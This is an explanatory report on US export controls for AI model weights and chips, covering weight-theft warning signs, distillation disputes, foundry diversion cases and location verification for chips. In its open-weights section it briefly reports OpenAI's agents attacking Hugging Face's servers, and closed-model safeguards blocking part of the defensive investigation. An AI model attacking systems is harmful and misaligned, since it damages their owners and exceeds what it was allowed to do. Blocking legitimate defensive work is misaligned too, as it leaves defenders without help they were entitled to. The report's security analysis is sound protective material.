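The January 2025 control, entry 4E091, covered the parameters of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's capability. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection.

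BIS's technical notes count six operations per parameter for each piece of training data, the same rule of thumb that a cloud provider can use to estimate a customer's work. A trillion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens would just reach the threshold:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

If the chips achieved 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 25,000 H100s for about 117 days.

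The size of a weight file is a poor guide to whether the entry covered it, because the threshold was set in training operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

Exporters needed a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presumptively deny the license unless the destination was one of 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception let companies headquartered in the United States or one of these places receive weights without an individual license if they met certain security conditions, but not in D:5 countries or Macau. The control also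 covered weights trained abroad on advanced AI chips subject to the EAR. It put no new restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

BIS left several kinds of model outside the entry:

- **Published models.** The entry covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.
- **Closed models behind the open frontier.** The entry excluded a closed model if its training used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable published model. As open models improved, this exclusion would have grown.
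- **Models derived from published ones.** A company could train published weights further without a license, up to a limit.

Summaries of the rule give different figures for that limit. The entry limited additional training to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the most capable published model, whichever was higher. If that number was 2 × 10²⁶, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If it was 8 × 10²⁵, 25 percent was only 2 × 10²⁵, so the limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵. BIS's preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry was the binding text.

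### Red flag 28

The Diffusion Rule added one red flag for weights, red flag 28, to Supplement No. 3. The flag applied when a company provided computing services to help train a model covered by 4E091 and the customer, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so.

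BIS was mainly thinking of American cloud providers that train models for the US subsidiaries of foreign companies. A subsidiary could immediately send the finished weights to its parent company, and BIS warned that the provider might then have aided a violation.

The flag depended entirely on where the customer's group had its headquarters. A Swiss drug company's American subsidiary would have raised it just as a Chinese company's would, because Switzerland was not on the list. This would not have burdened providers much, because few customers buy enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $175 million on H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour. The bigger weakness was that the flag did not help developers detect theft of their weights.

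### The repeal and the rules that remain

BIS announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before the compliance date of May 15, 2025.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a "rule" under federal law.

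Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and the provision that extended it to weights trained abroad. Red flag 28 depended on 4E091, so it no longer applies to any models. A compliance manual that still lists this red flag needs updating.

Unpublished weights from the United States are ordinarily subject to the EAR, even if no specific entry covers them. An exporter therefore needs a license to send them to a party on the Entity List if that party's listing covers all items subject to the EAR, as many listings do. It also needs one if it has knowledge that the recipient will use them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These "catch-all" controls work best when the recipient's identity reveals the purpose, as with a missile laboratory.

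Treasury sanctions bar Americans from most dealings with blocked parties, which can include supplying them with a model. Trade-secret law applies to theft even if the thief never leaves the country. The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets and up to 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so access limits and logs also help the owner in court.

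The government can also restrict access to a model even if its weights are not moved. *Too hot to handle* (Blaze News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and that Anthropic temporarily disabled a model in response. *The Once And Future Fable #4*, by thezvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who treated the restriction as an export control. The restriction's legal basis is unclear.

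### What a holder of weights can watch for

BIS has no current list of red flags for weights, so a company that holds them has to make its own. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is a useful starting point because it describes 38 ways an attacker could obtain weights. Many of these attacks leave traces in network logs, file systems or personnel records.

**Large outbound transfers.** A transfer to an unfamiliar address deserves attention when it is about the size of a model. A backup or a move to a new cloud provider can look the same, so the holder should require staff to register planned transfers and should investigate any that are unregistered.

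A copy of the weights in a new place is a warning sign. To spot one, the holder needs an inventory of every authorized copy, including backups and the intermediate versions saved during training. A version saved a week before the end of training may be almost as useful to a thief as the final one. Most unexpected copies will turn out to be ones that engineers made for tests, but these are still worth deleting because each one gives a thief another place to look.

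**People with undisclosed ties.** In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI computing systems and were not model weights, but an upload with no work purpose and a concealed outside job are warning signs for weights too. Nationality is not a warning sign, and a company that treats it as one will investigate many innocent employees and overlook anyone who sells access for money.

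Contractors need the same checks. A technician who maintains the storage system may be able to copy the weights even if he has never worked on the model. The holder should compare the list of people who can read the files with the list of people who need to, and ask about anyone who appears only on the first.

**Requests to host the weights elsewhere.** Some customers ask for a copy of the weights to run on their own servers. A hospital or defense ministry may do so because it cannot send its data to an outside company. The request is more suspicious if the customer has no such reason, will not name the site, or refuses an inspection. The developer can use the same ownership and site checks as a chip seller. It should also ask who will administer the servers, because an administrator can usually copy the weights.

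### How long a transfer takes

At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Someone who starts the copy at midnight would finish before the security team arrived in the morning. If the holder limits the speed of outbound traffic, the transfer takes longer:

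| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times, and compressing it to half a byte halves them. The limit gives the holder days or weeks to notice a theft but doesn't prevent one, and the extra time helps little if nobody reads the alerts.

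A low limit on outgoing data is practical because a chatbot's answers take up very little data. A server that produces 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends 160 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending 1 terabyte would take more than a year and a half. But a busy service may have a thousand such servers, which together could send the same amount in about 14 hours. The holder therefore has to watch each server's traffic as well as the total. Image and video services send much more data, which makes a strict limit harder to apply.

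When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it said they included early limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. Such limits cover only the network. A terabyte fits on a matchbox-sized portable drive, so the holder also has to control removable storage and access to the machines.

### The engineers with hard drives

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held about 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to train a model there and bring it back to China.

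They had a practical reason to travel with the data, since sending 80 terabytes at 100 megabits per second would take about 74 days. The finished model would be much smaller, so they could easily have sent it home over the network or carried it on a pocket-sized drive.

The case shows warning signs for both chips and weights. If the servers had eight H100s each, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold for the remote-access control that BIS introduced in November 2026. A data center operator could have noticed the size of the rental and asked who owned the customer. A customer arriving with suitcases of drives is more unusual than a large rental, although film studios and research laboratories also ship large datasets on drives.

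The 2025 weights control would probably have made no difference, even if BIS had enforced it. BIS had set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations to catch only the largest models in the world. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, 2,400 H100s would need more than three years to reach that threshold. A model trained there for a few months would have fallen far below it, and the engineers could still have taken home a useful one.

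### When capability moves without the weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on another model's answers. The student can acquire some of the other model's abilities even if its developer never sees that model's weights. The method is common and usually lawful, and AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

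In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a House of Representatives committee.

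The signs that Anthropic described were mostly patterns across accounts:

- groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times
- large numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills, such as programming
- requests for the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful as training data
- a rapid shift to a new Claude model soon after its release

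A single account might show nothing unusual, since a company testing its own product can send thousands of similar prompts and many customers want step-by-step reasoning. Shared payments and timing across accounts are better evidence because honest customers have little reason to divide their work among hundreds of accounts with false identities.

The three companies did not immediately respond to press inquiries about Anthropic's claims. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. It said that it had not intentionally trained on their output, but that some web pages it collected contained answers generated by those models. That explanation is plausible, since such text is now common online, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported later.

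Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a student model learned. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, about 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which it trained V3. But developers use small sets of good examples in the last stages of training, where they can have a large effect. Under the same assumption, MiniMax's exchanges come to about 26 billion tokens, a large amount for that purpose.

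BIS had anticipated distillation in entry 4E091. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A student model trained with only 3 × 10²⁴ operations on answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train would therefore have exceeded the threshold. But all three accused companies have published the weights of major models, and the entry would not have applied to those because it excluded published weights.

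A developer's main defense now is to screen its customers. It can refuse service to companies in certain countries, look for linked accounts and limit how much a new account can use. These checks have to happen while the customer is asking questions, because the developer cannot take back its answers.

### Open weights

An open-weight developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, so it can't screen end users. Screening depends on a seller that knows who the buyer is and can refuse the sale. The developer may see the first downloads, but each recipient can pass on copies without its knowledge. Under the EAR, published weights are generally not subject to export controls, so a downloader in Beijing needs no license.

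A developer can write restrictions into an open-weight model's license, but the weights will still run for someone who ignores them. The developer also can't see what people do with the model on their own hardware, or stop them by banning an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Anthropic's closed models, where the company could detect possible biological weapons work and ban the accounts.

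BIS accepted these risks in 2025 because it judged that open models' benefits outweighed them for the time being. Small companies and independent researchers could use and study the models, and BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also believed the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. That gap has since become harder to judge. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the leading closed models overall but outperforms some of them on certain tasks, according to CBS News.

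In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recently used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on closed models blocked some of the work.

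Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can keep them from a restricted company, but chip controls can still limit how widely the company uses the model. One server may be enough to run a copy for a small team, but serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, which the company has to buy or rent.

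## Checks by chip foundries and packaging firms

A restricted company that cannot buy or rent enough AI chips can design its own, but it needs a foundry to make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR cover the advanced AI chips that TSMC and its few rivals make. A company that a foundry would refuse may therefore order through another firm, which presents the design as its own or understates the chip's performance, then passes the chips on.

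A foundry prints many copies of a design on a silicon disc called a wafer, and each copy cut from the wafer is a die. A packaging firm mounts one or more dies in a case, often beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that most AI chips need. If the designer hires a separate packaging firm, the foundry ships bare dies and may never see the finished chip.

### The Sophgo case

The United States restricted Huawei's access to foreign-made chips in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

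In an August letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that TSMC had produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. According to the letter, Sophgo ordered them as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

The letter puts the number of dies in the "millions", citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials had told it the number was more than 2 million. That is consistent with the value of the order. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would have to yield 40 working dies to reach 2 million. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, and defects always ruin some. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processor uses two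 dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million processors.

TSMC cut off Sophgo, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and the committee still called the penalty "potential" in its letter sixteen months later. The amount equals the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, reports that the equipment maker agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed shipments worth about $126 million to SMIC, a Chinese foundry. But SMIC was openly the customer in that case, while Sophgo deceived TSMC, according to the committee, and that could count in TSMC's favor.

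### The red flags of 2023 and 2024

TSMC could lawfully make chips for a Chinese designer if the chips stayed below the performance limits and the designer was not on a restricted-party list. TSMC therefore had to judge the chip as well as check Sophgo's nationality.

BIS added five red flags in October 2023, partly to help foundries with these checks. Red flag 19 applies to a chip or assembly with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, regardless of the performance the customer claims. Others cover customers that advertise that they can develop advanced chips, customers that work for Chinese companies involved with supercomputers, and end users that plan to make restricted chips later.

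In its January 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why red flag 19 was inadequate. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the limits in entry 3A090, and the flag did not help foundries with those orders. A customer could also order a die just below 50 billion transistors and have a packaging firm build it into a more powerful product.

The eight red flags of December 2024 mainly concern companies that supply equipment and services to chip factories. They include these situations:

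- A factory that makes only older kinds of chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
- A distributor with no factory orders equipment that suppliers normally customize for the end user.
- A new customer shares senior managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List.
- A customer asks for an item that the supplier originally designed for a company now on the Entity List.
- The customer's building has a physical connection, such as a bridge, to a factory that makes advanced chips.

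Engineers often change employers, so one engineer shared by a new customer and a listed company is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the customer also orders the same equipment that the listed company used to buy. The equipment supplier is well placed to notice this because it knows the engineers from earlier installations.

### The presumption of January 2025

A foundry or packaging firm that exports an advanced logic chip must now presume, even without a red flag, that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The presumption covers any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. Most recent phone and laptop processors meet that description. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging firms, so a distributor can still classify a chip by its TPP.

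The rule originally gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer.** An "approved" or "authorized" designer provides a data sheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is low enough.
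- **Packaging by an approved firm.** A packaging firm on BIS's list gives the same attestation.

A package qualifies if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text included no figure for 2028.

BIS chose these measures because the foundry and packaging firm can verify them. A foundry always knows which process it used, but it may find it hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file, and its contract with the customer may forbid it to analyze the file.

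#### Some chips put through the test

The rule estimates the transistor count of each die from its size:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter. The packager adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. These examples assume 90 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometer process:

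| Contents of the package | Approximated count | Below the limit in 2026? | Below the limit in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 250 mm² die | 22.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Two 250 mm² dies | 45 billion | No | No |
| One 360 mm² die, no HBM | 32.4 billion | No | Yes |
| One 360 mm² die with HBM | 32.4 billion | No | No |
| One 665 mm² die | 59.9 billion | No | No |

BIS wants the count from a trusted packager because a foundry that ships bare dies cannot tell whether the designer will put one or two in each package.

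The 665-square-millimeter die matches a published estimate for the Ascend 910B. A die little more than half that size would still exceed 30 billion transistors. Sophgo could not have qualified as a trusted designer because it is Chinese. Under this rule, TSMC would therefore have needed a license for the dies even if it did not know that Huawei was involved.

The formula usually overstates the real count, because designers rarely fill a die as densely as the process allows. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters, but the formula gives about 74 billion. Ordinary chips can also exceed the limit, such as Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor with 57 billion transistors. Such a chip has to go through the trusted-designer route, which depends on the chip's actual performance.

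A low transistor count is less reassuring than the Bureau of Industry and Security suggests when it says a chip below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. A quarter of an H100, about 204 square millimeters, would have a total processing performance of nearly 4,000 but only 28.5 billion transistors, assuming 140 million per square millimeter. Its performance density would be the same as the full chip's, so it would still fall under 3A090.a. The attestation removes the presumption but does not change the chip's classification. A foundry should therefore still ask questions about a small die that seems to consist mostly of arithmetic units.

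### Approved and authorized designers

BIS approves designers individually. Its first list named 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and MediaTek. A separate list named 24 packaging firms, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung, and TSMC. An applicant must describe its ownership and any ties to governments or militaries, list the advanced chips it expects to handle, and agree to visits by US officials. Restricted companies cannot apply.

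Authorized designer status is temporary and does not require individual approval. Designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. They also agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter, along with the models and quantities of the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it sold them.

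The report includes a vetting form, and any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Some questions repeat the general flags of Supplement No. 3. Others ask whether:

- the designer's email address lacks the company's domain name
- its website is hosted in a different region from its office
- a supposedly civilian company shares an address with a military facility
- company records contradict what it says about its business, such as its size
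- it is paying more than the market price

Overpayment is a useful sign because a company that can't order openly may pay extra for someone else's place in the queue. The question about website hosting will produce many false alarms, since small companies often host their sites abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed stricter conditions for keeping authorized IC designer status from April 13, 2026, to December 31, 2026. From then on, only designers that have applied for approval keep the status, and it lapses 180 days after they apply.

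Read literally, the April text penalizes early applicants. A designer that applied on December 31, 2026 would remain authorized until June 29, 2027, but one with an application pending since May 2026 would lose that status as soon as the new date passed, because its 180 days would already have run out. BIS probably did not intend this, but a foundry should check the application date before it accepts a 2027 order.

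### What changed in November 2026

For 18 months, it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the foundry rule. The presumption determined how a foundry should classify a chip, but the worldwide license requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had reopened the gap that Huawei had used. BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still violate the controls, but he didn't address the cases that worried Warren, in which the foundry doesn't know that the customer is a front. As far as the House Select Committee on China knew, foundries had kept following the foundry rule anyway.

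According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule imposes a worldwide license requirement on foundries and packaging firms that transfer certain 3A090.a chips when the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The new rule also makes the presumption harder to overcome, though accounts of the change differ. BIS says it reduced the number of ways to overcome it for designers in places that need a license to receive AI chips. Morrison Foerster similarly says that the ways affected depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes a broader change, under which only approved and authorized designers can overcome the presumption. On that reading, other designers can no longer do so with a low transistor count and a trusted packager.

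The change affects designers in Singapore and Malaysia. They cannot be authorized because both countries now face a license requirement for AI chips and neither belongs to Country Group A:1 or A:5. BIS is concerned that a Chinese company could set up a design firm in such a country and order chips through it. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that losing the approved-packager route could also hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which used it to handle orders from third countries quickly.

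Israel's position is less clear. Its designers cannot be authorized either, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not approved. Before November, a foundry making a car-camera chip with 10 billion transistors for an Israeli startup could overcome the presumption with a statement from an approved packaging firm. Under Steptoe's reading, the foundry now needs a license unless BIS approves the startup. But Israel belongs to group A:6, whose members were exempt from the 2023 destination-based requirement, and it is not among the five countries added in November. BIS's description therefore seems to leave the packaging routes open to Israeli designers. A foundry with Israeli customers should check the amended Note 1 to 3A090.a before relying on either account.

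### What a foundry can see

A foundry and a server seller each have information that the other lacks:

| Question | Foundry or packaging firm | Server seller |
|---|---|---|
| How powerful is the chip? | Knows the process and die area, but may have to infer the performance | Knows the model and its TPP |
| Who designed it? | Knows who placed the order, who may be a front | Usually knows from the brand |
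| Where will it run? | Seldom knows | Can ask for the address and inspect the site |
| Does the quantity make sense? | Can compare the wafer order with the designer's known products and sales | Can compare the order with the site's power supply |

A foundry may also recognize a design. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the 2020 restrictions, so its engineers could in principle have compared Sophgo's die with the older one. It isn't publicly known whether the designs were similar enough to reveal the connection to Huawei, or whether TSMC's contracts would have allowed the comparison.

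Refusing an order is also more effective at this stage. If one server distributor turns a buyer away, the buyer can try dozens of others, but only a handful of foundries can make an advanced AI chip, and moving a design to a different foundry takes months. The foundry has weeks to investigate while it produces the wafers, and it can still hold the finished dies. Once a packaging firm ships the chips to the designer, the foundry usually has no right to find out where they go.

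## Checks after the chips are delivered

A check before shipment can only test the buyer's plans. An AI server may run for five years or more, and in that time its operator can sell it, move it or go bankrupt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, and gave the 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another provider. That is enough power for about 5,000 eight-chip H100 servers. When a tenant of that size leaves, the installation address on the old order forms no longer shows where its machines are.

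Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. Most of the methods below verify only the location, so they would miss a restricted company that rents the chips remotely.

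### Inspections

BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carry out many of them, and agents travel from the United States to do more. Neither the officers nor the agents have police powers abroad, so they need the cooperation of the host government and the company.

Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a company on its Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days. Listing removes license exceptions and adds paperwork to the company's orders. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Steptoe reports that under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

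The inspector should arrive with the seller's list of serial numbers. Each server has a number on its case, and each data center chip has its own number, which software can read when the server is running. Checking only the labels is quick but weak, because anyone can print a label. In a case against people associated with Supermicro, prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers to pass inspections. The inspector should therefore have the operator switch on the servers, and then check the numbers read from the chips against the seller's list.

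Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose 25 of the 250 servers in the earlier example have disappeared. If the inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see those machines, the chance that at least one is missing is about 89 percent. If only one server has disappeared, the chance falls to 8 percent. Sampling works well against someone who sells off a large part of a delivery, if the inspector chooses the sample and the operator doesn't know the choice in advance.

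The greater difficulty is that BIS has few inspectors. It had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad in the mid-2020s, and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, reported that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In the early 2020s, BIS completed somewhat over 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide for all controlled items. If each visit takes three working days, including travel and the report, one officer can make about 80 a year. These figures predate the November 2026 rule, which extended license requirements to four Southeast Asian countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described BIS's resources in 2025 as "extremely constrained".

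#### Visits by suppliers and auditors

A supplier can send its own staff to check the chips, but they can inspect only what its contracts allow. A hosting company may not have the right to open its tenants' racks. Operators dislike these visits because an inspector may learn who their customers are and how they built their systems.

A supplier's strongest response to a refused inspection is to stop selling to the customer. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. This prevents further deliveries but doesn't recover the chips Megaspeed already has.

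Huang had earlier said that his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed this at the hearing, saying that the chips were reportedly turning up in data centers in Shanghai. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even an accurate count would not settle the dispute, because someone could have moved the chips afterward.

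Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would check customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce this or what happens to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A supplier has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong at a large customer's site. An independent auditor has less of that interest but charges a fee for each visit, and the parties have to agree on who pays it.

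### Records the seller already has

Manufacturers and distributors learn about their machines through ordinary customer service. A warranty claim includes a serial number and a return address. A support engineer may receive log files with the server's time zone and network settings, and a firmware download can leave a record of an account name and an internet address. Linking these records to the original order is inexpensive because the seller has already collected them. Most of the work is joining databases kept by different departments or companies.

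| Record | What a mismatch looks like | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claim | The server went to Johor, but the return comes from Shenzhen | The customer uses a regional repair agent |
| Repair visit | The customer asks for a technician at a site that isn't on the order | The customer has moved and forgot to report it |
| Support call | The caller gives a serial number that belongs to another company's order | The first buyer resold the server lawfully |
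| Firmware download | An account in Malaysia downloads updates only from Chinese addresses | An engineer is traveling or works remotely |
| Log file | The server's network settings name another company | The operator hosts the server for a tenant |
| Telemetry | A group of servers stops reporting on the same day | The site has lost power or changed its firewall |

A complete lack of service requests can also be a sign of diversion. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days in 2024, about half of them caused by faults in a chip or its memory. At that rate, 2,000 H100s would have roughly 170 such faults a year. Many faults need only a restart, and large operators keep spare parts and make their own repairs. But if a small cloud company buys 2,000 chips and never asks for a repair in two years, the seller should ask where the chips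 are.

Service records miss diverted machines whose owners never contact the manufacturer. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, so a smuggler's customer can get repairs elsewhere. Resellers can also hide the end user by filing all warranty claims under their own name.

A seller that finds a mismatch must treat it as a red flag for further sales and service. This gives a careless company a reason not to connect its databases, since it can say it never noticed the mismatch. BIS's rule against self-blinding limits that defense.

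### Measuring location by signal delay

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. No signal on the network can go much faster, so the time a chip takes to answer a message sets a limit on how far away it is:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Dividing by 2 accounts for the signal's round trip. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server that sent the request. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

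The check requires a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. The server sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature identifies the chip that answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method with Nvidia's H100.

For a landmark server in Singapore, the results would look like this:

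| Reply time | Greatest distance | What the reply establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in Singapore or close by in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 5 ms | 500 km | The chip is not in Thailand or China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China, but could be in southern Thailand |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away |

The last row doesn't indicate diversion. A slow reply may come from a chip that is in Johor but has a bad connection, and the operator then has to fix the connection or prove the location in another way. A quick reply is much more informative, because interference can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. Relaying the message to Shenzhen and back only adds to the delay. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers the delay method harder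 to falsify and precise enough for export controls.

A location check must be more precise near a border to show which country a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out a site across the border. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow the area where the chip could be.

The method also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. A dishonest landmark operator could report false times. Some military and research sites keep their chips off outside networks. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The seller would then know that the chip had stopped answering, but would still have to find out whether it was in China, in storage or broken.

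IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest available option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Neither finding establishes the cost of following up on chips that don't respond, which could be far higher because people have to visit the sites.

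Another approach, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, is for machines to regularly confirm that their neighbors are still there. Without disclosing exact locations, this would reveal that an operator had sold 20 of its 250 servers. It would not detect that the operator had moved all 250 together.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

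In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring groups of its data center chips. It told the press that the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for general use in May 2026 and doesn't charge for it.

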